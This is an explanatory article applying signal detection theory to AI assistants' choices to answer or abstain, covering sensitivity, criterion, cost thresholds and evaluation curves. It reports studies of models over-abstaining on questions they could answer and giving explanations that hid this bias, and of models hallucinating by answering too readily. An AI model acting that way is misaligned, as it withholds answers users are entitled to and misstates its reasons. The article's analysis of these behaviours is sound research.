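# When an AI assistant should answer, hedge or abstain: a signal detection analysis

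## What is signal detection theory, and how does it describe an assistant's choice to answer?

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how an observer decides from noisy evidence whether something is present. It is mainly used to separate two causes of the observer's mistakes. The evidence may look much the same whether the thing is present or absent, or the observer may have good evidence but say "yes" too readily or too rarely. Sensitivity measures how well the observer can tell presence from absence, and the criterion measures how much evidence the observer requires before saying "yes".

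An AI assistant faces this kind of choice whenever someone asks it a question. It runs on a large language model, a program that generates text piece by piece by assigning probabilities to possible continuations, and it can nearly always produce some answer. The assistant can give that answer, hedge (give it but mark it as uncertain) or abstain (decline to answer for lack of knowledge or evidence). It will hallucinate, or present false statements as fact, if it answers too readily, and withhold correct answers if it answers too rarely. Counting its mistakes does not show whether it needs more knowledge, a better ability to tell which of its answers are correct, or just a stricter rule for answering.

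### From radar to psychophysics

The textbook example of signal detection, used in Hanover College's *Signal Detection Theory*, is a Second World War radar operator deciding whether a faint mark on the screen was an aircraft or noise. Acoustics Today (2021) traces the mathematics to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, where Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote papers on ideal signal detectors in the 1950s. Their colleague Spike Tanner applied the ideas to psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to sensation. David Green and John Swets summarised the early work in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966), still the classic text.

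Part of the idea dates back to 1860, when Gustav Fechner proposed that sensations vary at random from one occasion to the next, as repeated weighings on an imperfect balance do (Wixted, 2026, *Signal Detection Theory*). Someone who compares a weight of 20 grams with one of 18 will sometimes feel the lighter one as heavier. On Fechner's account, the lighter weight really does feel heavier on those occasions, so the person isn't guessing. The frequency of these errors therefore shows how far apart the two sensations are relative to this random variation.

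### Two distributions and a cut-off

Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, uses the example of an observer on a foggy night who must decide whether someone else is in the street. The evidence is a sound like footsteps, perhaps an outline, and a trace of perfume. The theory assumes that the observer combines these cues into one number, the strength of the evidence that someone is there. Over many nights, the numbers form two bell-shaped distributions, one with a lower average for the empty street ("noise") and one with a higher average for the street with a person in it ("signal"). The two overlap, so no rule can be right every time. The observer picks a cut-off and says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds it.

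Each decision has one of four outcomes. Saying "yes" to a signal is a hit, and saying "no" to it is a miss. Saying "yes" to noise is a false alarm, and saying "no" to it is a correct rejection. The hit rate H is the share of signal cases that get a "yes", and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of noise cases that get one. The miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − FA, so H and FA together give the rates of all four outcomes.

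Calculating sensitivity and criterion from these two rates requires the function z. For a proportion p, z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, that has a share p of the area under the curve to its left. Half the area is to the left of the mean, so z(0.5) = 0. About 84% is to the left of the point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1.

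Now put the mean of the noise distribution at 0 and the mean of the signal distribution at d', let both have a standard deviation of 1, and call the cut-off x. The share of the signal distribution above x gives z(H) = d' − x. The share of the noise distribution above x gives z(FA) = −x. Subtracting the one from the other removes the cut-off and leaves the sensitivity:

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

Adding them and taking minus one half gives x − d'/2, which is the distance of the cut-off from the point midway between the two means. This is the criterion:

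c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

When c is 0, the cut-off is halfway between the centres of the two curves. The observer needs more evidence to say "yes" when c is positive, and less when it is negative. The best cut-off depends on how common signals are and how bad each kind of error is. The derivation assumes bell curves of equal width, which real data, including data from language models, match only roughly.

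### The ROC curve

If an observer's sensitivity stays the same while the criterion moves from very strict to very lax, hits and false alarms both rise from almost none to almost all. Plotting H against FA for every position of the criterion gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, a name that comes from radar. Rearranging the formula for d' gives the curve's equation, H = Φ[z(FA) + d'], where Φ is the inverse of z and turns a distance back into a proportion. An observer's criterion determines their position on the curve set by their sensitivity.

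When d' = 0, the curve is a diagonal line along which the hit rate equals the false alarm rate. As d' grows, the curve bows towards the upper left corner, where every signal gets a "yes" and no noise does. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes this as a number between 0.5 and 1. Landy shows that it equals the chance that an observer shown one signal and one noise case side by side picks the signal. For a language model, the AUC is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer comes with stronger evidence than a randomly drawn wrong one.

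The curve matters because a single pair of rates can be useless. An assistant that never abstains has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of exactly 1, and z(1) is infinite, so d′ cannot be calculated from them. A common fix is to add half a case to each of the four counts, but this doesn't show how well the assistant could have told the cases apart. It is better to record a graded measure of evidence for each answer, such as a confidence rating, and apply a series of cut-offs afterwards. Each cut-off gives one point on the curve, even though the assistant answered every question.

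### What the signal is when a model answers a question

When signal detection theory is applied to question answering, each question is one trial. The model produces a candidate answer. The signal is present if the candidate is right, and giving the answer counts as reporting the signal. A hit is giving a right answer, a false alarm is giving a wrong one, a miss is abstaining when the candidate is right, and a correct rejection is abstaining when it is wrong.

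Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, applied this mapping to factual questions. The evidence variable, which is compared with the criterion, was the average log probability that the model assigned to the tokens (words or fragments of words) in its answer. For an answer with n tokens t₁ … tₙ, this is (1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁). Cacioli notes that a threshold for abstaining is a criterion on this scale. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) instead uses the model's own report. It asks the model "Do you know the answer to the following question?" and counts a "Yes" as a hit if the model's answer was correct and as a false alarm if it was not.

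Two imaginary assistants both have d' = 1.5, but one is cautious, with c = +0.5, and the other answers more readily, with c = −0.5. For the cautious assistant, z(H) = 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 and z(FA) = −0.75 − 0.5 = −1.25, which give a hit rate of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.11. The same calculation for the other assistant gives a hit rate of 0.89 and a false-alarm rate of 0.40. The table also shows what each would do with 1,000 questions if 600 of its candidate answers were right.

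| | Cautious (c = +0.5) | Ready (c = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Right answers given | 359 | 537 |
| Right answers withheld | 241 | 63 |
| Wrong answers given | 42 | 161 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate, and here it is the same for both assistants. But the ready assistant makes nearly four times as many false statements, and the cautious one withholds two in five of its correct answers, so a user would find them very different to work with. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, found a similar pair of real models when testing whether models call an outside tool when they should. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini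 called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

Accuracy can also mislead by making equally good memories look different. Wixted describes two people in a memory test who must say whether they have seen each face before. One has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16, and the other has rates of 0.98 and 0.50. Both have a d' of about 2, but the first scores 84% correct and the second 74%, because the second says "seen it" more freely.

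### Three quantities, not two

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides how often a signal appears. A language model generates the answers being judged, so the share of signals depends on the model. That share is the base rate of correctness, the proportion of questions the model would get right if it answered all of them. In the table it was 60%. If it falls to 30% while d' and c stay the same, the cautious assistant gives about 180 right answers and 74 wrong ones, so 29% of the answers it gives are wrong, up from 11%. The ready assistant now gives more wrong answers (281) than right ones (268). These shares rise because fewer of the answers the assistants generate are correct, not because the assistants have become worse at judging their answers or quicker to give them.

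An assistant's performance therefore depends on how much the model knows, how well it tells its right answers from its wrong ones, and how readily it answers. If the model knows too little, developers can improve the training data, use a stronger model or give it a way to look things up. If its confidence is equally high on right and wrong answers, they can find a better evidence variable or train the model to tie its confidence to correctness. If its confidence is informative but the cut-off is in the wrong place, they only need to move the cut-off, which is usually far easier than the other fixes.

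Discussions of hallucination often treat the first two as one. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026), a conceptual paper, argues that a model may hallucinate because it lacks the relevant knowledge, which the paper classes as a failure of sensitivity, or because its criterion is too liberal. That division is useful, but ignorance alone does not produce a false statement. With a sensible criterion, a model that knew little but could detect its own ignorance perfectly would abstain often and never hallucinate.

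Psychologists call accuracy at a task Type-1 performance and the ability to monitor that accuracy Type-2 sensitivity. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) uses these terms and credits them to a 2003 paper by Susan Galvin and colleagues. In *How to measure metacognition* (2014), Fleming and Lau warned that a plain correlation between confidence and accuracy is a flawed measure of Type-2 sensitivity because it is also affected by response bias. They reviewed measures based on signal detection theory and ROC curves that avoid this problem.

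Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right, is different from how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) describes a model that reports 90% confidence on every question and is right 90% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which answers to withhold. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) gives the opposite case, a participant who assigns 100% confidence to every correct response and 99% to every incorrect one. These confidence levels are badly calibrated, but a cut-off between them would sort the answers without error.

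Cacioli's second paper also compares knowledge with self-monitoring in four open models of seven to nine billion parameters, small by current standards, on two sets of factual questions. On the trivia set, Gemma-2 was the most accurate, at 62.7%, but had the least informative confidence, with an AUC of 0.76. The most informative confidence, with an AUC of 0.85, came from the least accurate model, the base version of Llama-3, which was not trained to follow instructions and scored 47.8%. When Cacioli kept only the half of each model's answers in which it was most confident, Llama-3's accuracy rose by 26 points to 74.0% and Gemma-2's by 17 points to 80.1%. Gemma-2 gained less from withholding its less confident answers, but it stayed ahead because it knew more to begin with.

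Four models are too few to establish a general relation, and the ordering was different on the other set of questions. An earlier version of the paper reported a perfect inverse ranking, in which the more accurate a model was, the less well its confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. That result disappeared once Cacioli corrected an automatic scorer that had marked many long-winded right answers as wrong. In the corrected figures, accuracy is still a poor guide to how much a model would gain by abstaining, but the two could be related in principle. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* points out that, under signal detection theory, the ability to recognise one's correct responses depends heavily on how well one can do the task.

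### Other mappings, and the sign of c

Researchers have applied the same formulas to several other decisions. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin use a mapping similar to the one above, but their signal is that the question is answerable. If a model says the capital of Australia is Sydney, their mapping counts the reply as a hit because the question has an answer. If the signal is instead that the candidate answer is correct, the same reply is a false alarm. The answerable-question mapping suits tests with missing information or false premises, but it doesn't capture ordinary factual errors unless someone scores them separately.

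Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, study refusals, in which a model declines a request because meeting it could do harm. Dong and colleagues study whether a model should act or hold back, as do Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *AgentAbstain*. These studies do not all count the same response as the "yes", so a positive c can mean different things.

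| Signal | Response that counts as "yes" | A positive c means |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate answer is right | Giving it | More abstaining |
| The question is answerable | Asserting an answer | More abstaining |
| The request is harmful | Refusing | Less refusing |
| Action is warranted (Dong) | Acting | Less acting |
| Holding back is warranted (Liu) | Holding back | More acting |

Converting from one convention to the other swaps signal with noise and "yes" with "no", so the new hit rate is 1 − FA and the new false-alarm rate is 1 − H. Because z(1 − p) = −z(p), d' stays the same and c only changes sign. Liu and colleagues report a c of 0.47 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.01 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, at nearly the same sensitivity (1.78 and 1.73). With acting as the response, GPT-5.5's c is −0.47, so it was the more willing of the two to act. A reader who takes a positive c as a sign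 of caution would conclude the opposite from the reported values.

Whatever the mapping, a test needs cases of both signal and noise. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test containing only harmful requests, much as someone with amnesia who always said "yes" would on a memory test containing only familiar faces.

Authors differ on where to measure c from. Landy measures it from the mean of the noise distribution, not from the midpoint. In his worked example, an observer has 47 hits in 60 signal trials and 21 false alarms in 60 noise trials. This gives d' = 1.17 and, by his definition, c = 0.385. Measured from the midpoint, the same observer has c = −0.20 and leans slightly towards "yes".

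## How confident should an assistant be before it answers?

The best place for the criterion depends on what each outcome is worth. The simplest version of the problem leaves out hedging and gives the assistant 1 point for a right answer, −L points for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. L is the error penalty. If a candidate answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p − L(1 − p)

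Abstaining earns nothing, so answering pays when this is above zero, which means when p(1 + L) > L. Dividing by 1 + L gives the confidence threshold:

t = L/(1 + L)

When a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains (L = 1), the threshold is 50%, so the assistant should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) also uses penalties of 3 and 9, which give thresholds of 75% and 90%. At L = 9, one wrong answer cancels nine right ones, so a batch of equally confident answers gains points only if more than 90% are right. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, and even a wild guess has a higher expected score than abstaining.

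Adding the same number to the scores for all three outcomes, or multiplying those scores by the same positive number, doesn't change whether it is best to answer or abstain. Kalai and colleagues use this to replace the penalty for a wrong answer with a reward for abstaining. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0 and abstaining earns t. If leaving a question blank earns three quarters of a mark, a student should attempt it only when more than 75% sure. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) award 1 − τ for a right answer and deduct τ for a wrong one, where τ is the threshold they want. At τ = 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. For the same threshold, both schemes lead to the same decisions as the original penalty.

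### When silence also has a cost

Abstaining is rarely free, since the person who asked must look elsewhere or go without. Let a right answer be worth V, a wrong one cost C and abstaining cost A. Answering is then the better choice when

pV − (1 − p)C > −A

Splitting A into pA + (1 − p)A and collecting terms gives p(V + A) > (1 − p)(C − A), or

p/(1 − p) > (C − A)/(V + A)

The left side is the odds that the answer is correct. On the right side, C − A is what the assistant gains by withholding a wrong answer, and V + A is what it loses by withholding a correct one. Setting V = 1, C = L and A = 0 gives the simple rule again. If abstaining is at least as bad as being wrong, the assistant should always answer.

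Even a moderate penalty for declining to answer can greatly lower the confidence threshold. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) derive the rule p ≥ (L − C_R)/(1 + L) in *UtilityBench*, a test in which the penalty for a wrong answer, L, varies by question. C_R is the penalty for declining an answerable question. In their main experiments C_R is 2, twice the reward for a right answer, which lowers the threshold from 90% to 70% when L is 9 and from 75% to 25% when L is 3. The formula covers only answerable questions. Their scheme rewards abstaining on the others, such as those with a false premise.

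The idea of weighing errors against abstentions is much older than language models. In *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (2023), Franc, Prusa and Voracek credit it to C. K. Chow, whose paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) dealt with pattern recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it. Chow's version assigns a penalty of 0 to a correct classification, 1 to an error and something less than 1 to a rejection. The best system rejects an input whenever its probability of error exceeds the penalty for rejection. In the notation above, V = 0 and C = 1, so the system should answer when p > 1 − A.

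Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, restated Chow's rule for a choice between two classes and set the threshold at one half or higher. A lower threshold would have no effect, because the likelier of two options always has a probability of at least one half. The same reasoning applies when an assistant answers a true-or-false question. If abstaining carries no penalty and a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 or less, abstaining is never the better choice.

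An assistant can also lose more by not answering some questions than others. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, studied a small model that could pass science questions to a larger one for a fee. Passing a question on is worthwhile only when the larger model's chance of success exceeds the small model's by more than the fee. The small model failed on 49.1% of the questions. The larger model could answer some of these, amounting to 29.9% of all questions, but both models failed on the other 19.2%. A small model that predicted its own failures perfectly and passed them all on would therefore still have paid the fee for no benefit on that 19.2%.

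### From costs to the criterion

The rule so far uses the probability of being right, while signal detection theory places its cut-off on a scale of evidence. Bayes' rule connects the two. Before looking at the evidence, the odds that a candidate answer is right are π/(1 − π), where π is the base rate of correctness. The evidence multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the height of the "right answer" curve at that strength of evidence divided by the height of the "wrong answer" curve. The assistant should therefore answer when

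likelihood ratio > β = [(1 − π)/π] · (C − A)/(V + A)

For two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and means at 0 and d', the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at evidence x is d'x − d'²/2, or d'(x − d'/2). The quantity in brackets is the distance from the midpoint between the curves, which is how c is measured. Setting the logarithm equal to ln β and dividing by d' gives the best criterion:

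c = ln β / d'

Landy reaches the same result, with an extra d'/2 because he measures from the mean of the noise distribution.

Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the effects of the base rate and the costs on the criterion add up. Halving the odds of being right has the same effect as doubling the cost ratio. The two can also shift the criterion in opposite directions. In Landy's example of an airport baggage screener, the rarity of bombs increases the evidence the screener should need before raising an alarm, while the harm of missing one reduces it. When an assistant answers questions in a field where it knows little and mistakes have serious consequences, both factors favour abstaining.

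Landy reports that when the payoffs or base rates become lopsided, people typically move the criterion in the right direction, but not far enough to match the formula.

### A worked case

Suppose an assistant has d' = 1.5 and would get 60% of questions right if it answered them all. Abstaining carries no penalty, so β = (0.4/0.6) × L. At L = 9, β = 6 and c = 1.79/1.5 = 1.19. The hit rate is the share of the bell curve below 0.75 − 1.19 = −0.44, about 0.33, and the false-alarm rate is the share below −0.75 − 1.19 = −1.94, about 0.026. The table shows the results for 1,000 questions at four penalties, with scores calculated from unrounded values.

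| Penalty L | Threshold t | Criterion c | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Coverage | Share of answers wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | none (answers everything) | 600 | 400 | 100% | 40% | 600 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.27 | 508 | 126 | 63% | 20% | 381 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.46 | 368 | 45 | 41% | 11% | 233 |
| 9 | 90% | 1.19 | 197 | 10 | 21% | 5% | 104 |

Coverage is the share of questions that the assistant answers. If it answered every question regardless of the penalty, it would score 200 at L = 1, −600 at L = 3 and −3,000 at L = 9. However, caution at L = 9 makes the assistant withhold 403 of the 600 right answers it could have given.

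As the assistant becomes more cautious, a smaller share of the additional answers it withholds are wrong. Raising L from 0 to 1 makes it withhold 366 answers, three quarters of which are wrong. Raising L from 1 to 3 makes it withhold another 221, of which 37% are wrong, and raising L from 3 to 9 makes it withhold another 206, of which 17% are wrong. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes the same diminishing returns under Chow's rule.

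An assistant with better sensitivity loses far fewer right answers by being cautious. With the same knowledge but d' = 3, an assistant facing a penalty of 9 would give 490 right answers and 7 wrong ones. With d' = 0.5, it would answer fewer than one question in a thousand, because the evidence would almost never justify 90% confidence.

At L = 9 the threshold is 90%, yet only 5% of the answers given are wrong. Answers right at the threshold are wrong 10% of the time, but most answers have stronger evidence behind them, which lowers the average error rate. Hellman and Raviv's formula for the error rate under Chow's rule accounts for this by adding up the chance of error over every case above the threshold.

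A developer who judges the criterion by the average answer instead of the marginal one can set it too loosely. Suppose a developer who faces a penalty of 9 sees that only 5% of answers are wrong, concludes that the assistant is too cautious, and loosens the criterion until 10% are wrong. Coverage rises from 21% to about 39%, but the threshold drops to about 77%, so the marginal answer is now wrong 23% of the time and loses more than a point on average. With exactly nine right answers for each wrong one, the total score is zero, the same as if the assistant had answered nothing. In Terven and colleagues' scoring, the average score per question is coverage × (1 − share of answers wrong − τ), which is positive only if the accuracy of the answers given is above τ. But the score is highest when the marginal answer, not the average one, is right with probability τ.

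### Calibration and the base rate

A developer can set the cut-off on either a probability or raw evidence, such as the average log probability of the words in an answer. A cut-off on probability is convenient because it follows directly from the scoring, so at L = 9 it stays at 90% whether the questions are easy or hard. But it works only if the probabilities are calibrated. If an assistant reports 92% confidence in answers that are right 70% of the time, it will give those answers at L = 9 and lose an average of two points on each.

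For a single decision, calibration matters only near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the rejection cost is 0.2, so it is enough to know that the probability is above 0.8. Whether it is also above 0.88 or 0.96 makes no difference. An assistant whose users have different rejection costs needs accurate probabilities over a wider range, because its threshold changes with the user.

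Even calibrated confidence is of little use if it never varies, as in Cacioli's example. If the assistant in the worked case reported 60% on every question, it would answer everything at L = 1 and score 200 instead of 381. At L = 3, it would answer nothing and score 0 instead of 233.

A cut-off on raw evidence works even when the evidence can't be read as a probability, but its best position depends on the base rate. Suppose the assistant in the worked case moves to harder questions, of which it would get only 30% right, while its d' stays at 1.5 and the scoring stays the same. If it keeps the criterion that was best for L = 9, it gives 98 right answers and 18 wrong ones per 1,000 questions and scores about −65, which is worse than not answering at all. The best criterion is now 2.03 instead of 1.19, and with it the assistant would answer only 32 questions and score about 13.

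This difficulty remains when raw evidence is converted into probabilities. A common method, logistic calibration, multiplies the evidence by one constant, adds another, and uses an S-shaped curve to turn the result into a probability. The curve has exactly the right shape if the evidence follows the equal-width bell curves assumed above. In that case the added constant includes the logarithm of π/(1 − π), so the probabilities depend on the base rate of the questions used for fitting. On harder questions they will all be too high unless someone refits the added constant.

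Terven and colleagues tested what happens when a scorer is used on a different set of questions without being recalibrated. They trained a separate scorer to judge the answers of Qwen3-14B, an open model, and calibrated it on 500 questions from the trivia set TriviaQA. On new trivia questions, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%, the model with this scorer answered 30.9% of questions and got 14.5% of those wrong. With a calibrated filter based on the original model's own judgement, it answered 20.2% and got 23.0% of those wrong. They then applied the scorer, with the same calibration, to NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions. It still did better than the filter, but scored worse than always abstaining. Either a lower base rate of correct answers or a scorer that is worse at separating right from wrong answers on the new questions would produce this result, and the overall score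 does not distinguish the two explanations.

### Risk-coverage curves

Machine-learning researchers usually study abstention as selective prediction and plot it as a risk-coverage curve rather than an ROC curve. Yang and colleagues trace the modern form of this approach to work by Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener in 2010. Risk is the share of the given answers that are wrong. To draw the curve, a researcher accepts a model's answers one at a time, from most to least confident, and plots risk against coverage at each step. The worked case gives four points: 5% risk at 21% coverage, 11% at 41%, 20% at 63% and 40% at full coverage. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, explains that the curve would be a flat line at the overall error rate if confidence carried no information.

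The same improvement on the curve can look quite different depending on whether coverage (the share of questions answered) or the error rate is held fixed. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared two confidence measures for a Qwen model with seven billion parameters on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. One was the average log-likelihood of the answer, and the other came from having the model check its own answer. With coverage fixed at 80%, using self-checking instead of the average log-likelihood reduced the error rate from 36.9% to 27.1%. With the error rate fixed at 10%, it raised coverage from 0.9% to 46.3%. The advantage did not carry over fully to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. There self-checking reduced the error rate at 80% coverage from 44.4% to 39.5%, but summing the log-likelihoods instead of averaging them reduced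 it to 37.5%.

These two readings correspond to two ways of choosing a cut-off without setting a penalty for errors. A developer can set a maximum risk and answer as many questions as possible within it, or set a minimum coverage and make the risk as low as possible. Franc and colleagues proved that both lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's explicit penalties. The assistant answers when the probability of error is below some cut-off, and sometimes has to choose at random for cases exactly on it. Any such target therefore implies a penalty for errors. In the worked case, a maximum risk of 5% implies a penalty of about 9, and a maximum of 10% implies about 3.4.

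The main difference from the ROC curve lies in the base rate. The hit rate is a share of the right candidates and the false-alarm rate is a share of the wrong ones, so the mix of the two doesn't affect the ROC curve. Coverage and risk both depend on that mix:

coverage = πH + (1 − π)FA

risk = (1 − π)FA / coverage

The same ROC curve corresponds to a different risk-coverage curve for each base rate. The risk-coverage curve is therefore more useful than the ROC curve for estimating how many errors users will see, but less useful for measuring how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

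The problem is worst when researchers reduce the risk-coverage curve to the area under it, where lower is better. Consider a model that gets 30% of questions right but ranks every right answer above every wrong one. Its risk is zero up to 30% coverage and then climbs to 70% at full coverage, so the area under its curve is 0.34. A model that gets 66% right, but whose confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, has the same area because its risk is 34% at every level of coverage. The area under the ROC curve is 1 for the first model and 0.5 for the second.

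Some researchers subtract the smallest area that a model of the same accuracy could achieve, hoping to measure ranking alone. Traub and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, cite several works showing that the corrected figure still depends on overall accuracy. They also object that the area gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. A wrong answer near the top of the ranking counts towards the risk at almost every level of coverage, while one near the bottom counts only when coverage is nearly complete.

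A model trained to say "I don't know" in its own words has no adjustable cut-off, so it gives a single point rather than a curve of risk against the share of questions answered. Comparing its answers' accuracy with another system's would favour whichever abstains more. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) avoids this by adjusting the other system's confidence threshold until both answer the same share of questions, and then comparing their risks.

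## Do language models behave as the theory assumes?

When a model abstains, it usually gives no candidate answer, so nobody can tell whether the answer it withheld was right, and d' can't be calculated without knowing that. The cautious assistant in the first example gave 359 right answers and 42 wrong ones and abstained on the other 599 questions. Its d' was 1.5 because 241 of the withheld answers were right. If only 50 of them had been right, the same counts would give a d' of about 2.6, and if 530 had been right, a d' below 0.1. A benchmark that counts only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions therefore can't distinguish good judgement from abstaining almost at random.

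Whether a model was right to abstain on a factual question depends on the answer it would have given, which researchers don't see when it abstains. They can force an answer, use another model's answer as a stand-in, or have the model answer every question and record a confidence score. These methods aren't needed when a test's designers decide in advance which cases call for holding back, as Liu and colleagues did for agents.

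*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) retested models on questions where they had chosen an "Unknown" option, this time without that option. The models got about 66% right, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The paper concludes that a bias, not an inability to answer, caused these abstentions. In signal detection terms, the models had some evidence but a strict criterion. Whether it was too strict depends on the scoring. If a right answer scores one point and an abstention scores zero, a 66% chance of being right justifies answering only when a wrong answer loses less than about two points. The models attributed at least 94.6% of these abstentions to the question being unanswerable, so their explanations did not reveal the bias.

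*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained versions of a model with different penalties for wrong answers. The version trained with no penalty almost never abstained, so its answers served as a stand-in for those the other versions withheld. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, it solved a third of the problems on which the version trained with a penalty of 1 abstained, and 75.2% of those on which the version trained with a penalty of 10 abstained. The confidence thresholds for answering under these penalties are 50% and 91%, so on average both versions were right to abstain, although the version trained with the higher penalty abstained on many problems that it could probably have solved.

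Abstentions can be hard to recognise. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of open models, 12.7% of replies declared an abstention in the first sentence and another 7.7% abstained without declaring it there. For three of the models, nearly every abstention lacked this opening declaration, and a rule-based grader missed almost all of them.

### Choosing an evidence variable

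Giving every answer a confidence score avoids these difficulties, but there are several scores to choose from. One is the probability the model assigned to its answer, which many commercial systems don't provide. Another is a confidence rating that the model generates in words or numbers. A third is agreement, the share of repeated attempts at the question that produce the same answer.

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) compared confidence scores that need no access to a model's internals. They tested two models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, on 99 trivia questions. Each model stated its confidence along with its answer, then estimated in a separate call the probability that the answer was true (P(True)). It also answered each question three more times. The table gives the AUC for each score.

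| Evidence variable | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| P(True), stated afterwards | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more samples | 0.765 | 0.790 |

DeepSeek made nine errors and Sonnet eight, so the small differences between the first two rows mean little. Agreement is a weak signal because four of DeepSeek's nine errors came back in all three additional samples. A right answer can't score higher than unanimous agreement, so it can at best tie with these four errors. This limits the AUC to 0.78, close to DeepSeek's 0.765. Repeating a question can expose an unstable guess but not a consistent misconception. Averaging agreement with stated confidence gave no reliable improvement for either model.

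Earlier comparisons disagree on whether stated confidence or answer probability is the better measure. Cacioli cites work by Mark Steyvers and colleagues in which token probabilities separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Katherine Tian and colleagues in which stated confidence could do better for models trained to follow instructions. Stated confidence is also coarse. According to Cacioli, *Rescaling confidence* found that more than 78% of responses on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers. A model's d' for separating its right answers from its wrong ones therefore depends on how its confidence is measured.

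A model's own decisions to abstain may not follow any of these scores closely. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, decisions were only weakly consistent with stated confidence across ten versions of open models. On average, the decisions also didn't reflect all the information in P(True), though this result depended on how the researchers coded abstentions. An ROC curve drawn from a confidence score shows what a developer could achieve by applying a cut-off to that score, not how the model decides when to abstain.

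### Does temperature only move the criterion?

In experiments with people, changing the payoffs should move the criterion and leave sensitivity alone, because the stimulus stays the same. Cacioli tested whether temperature does the same to a language model in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, the March 2026 study that uses an answer's average log probability as the evidence variable. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. If the model gives token i a score zᵢ, its probability at temperature T is

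pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

At a low temperature, the model almost always picks the token with the highest score, and at a high temperature it picks other tokens more often. Changing the temperature resembles changing the criterion, because it leaves the scores for a given context unchanged and alters only how they turn into probabilities. But Cacioli pointed out from the start that the analogy is weakened because temperature can also change the answer that the model's confidence is about.

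Cacioli registered the hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. Three models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. If temperature only shifted the criterion, the AUC would stay constant within a margin of 0.016 while c changed steadily. The table shows the results on TriviaQA at the lowest and highest temperatures.

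| Model | AUC, T = 0.1 | AUC, T = 2.0 | c, T = 0.1 | c, T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.738 | 0.809 | −2.85 | −2.07 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.620 | 0.764 | −2.88 | −2.56 |
| Llama-3-8B base | 0.751 | 0.857 | −2.51 | −1.43 |

Across both sets of questions, the AUC rose by between 0.07 and 0.15, far outside the margin. Accuracy fell at the same time, from 59.2% to 33.6% for the Llama base model on TriviaQA. The criterion, c, also moved, but in the opposite direction to the paper's analogy, which describes low temperatures as conservative and high ones as liberal. It was most liberal at the lowest temperature.

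Here, c describes where the answers' log probabilities lie relative to boundaries that Cacioli fixed in advance. A value of −2.88 corresponds to hit and false-alarm rates of more than 99%. Because the models answered every question, c does not measure how much evidence a model required before answering.

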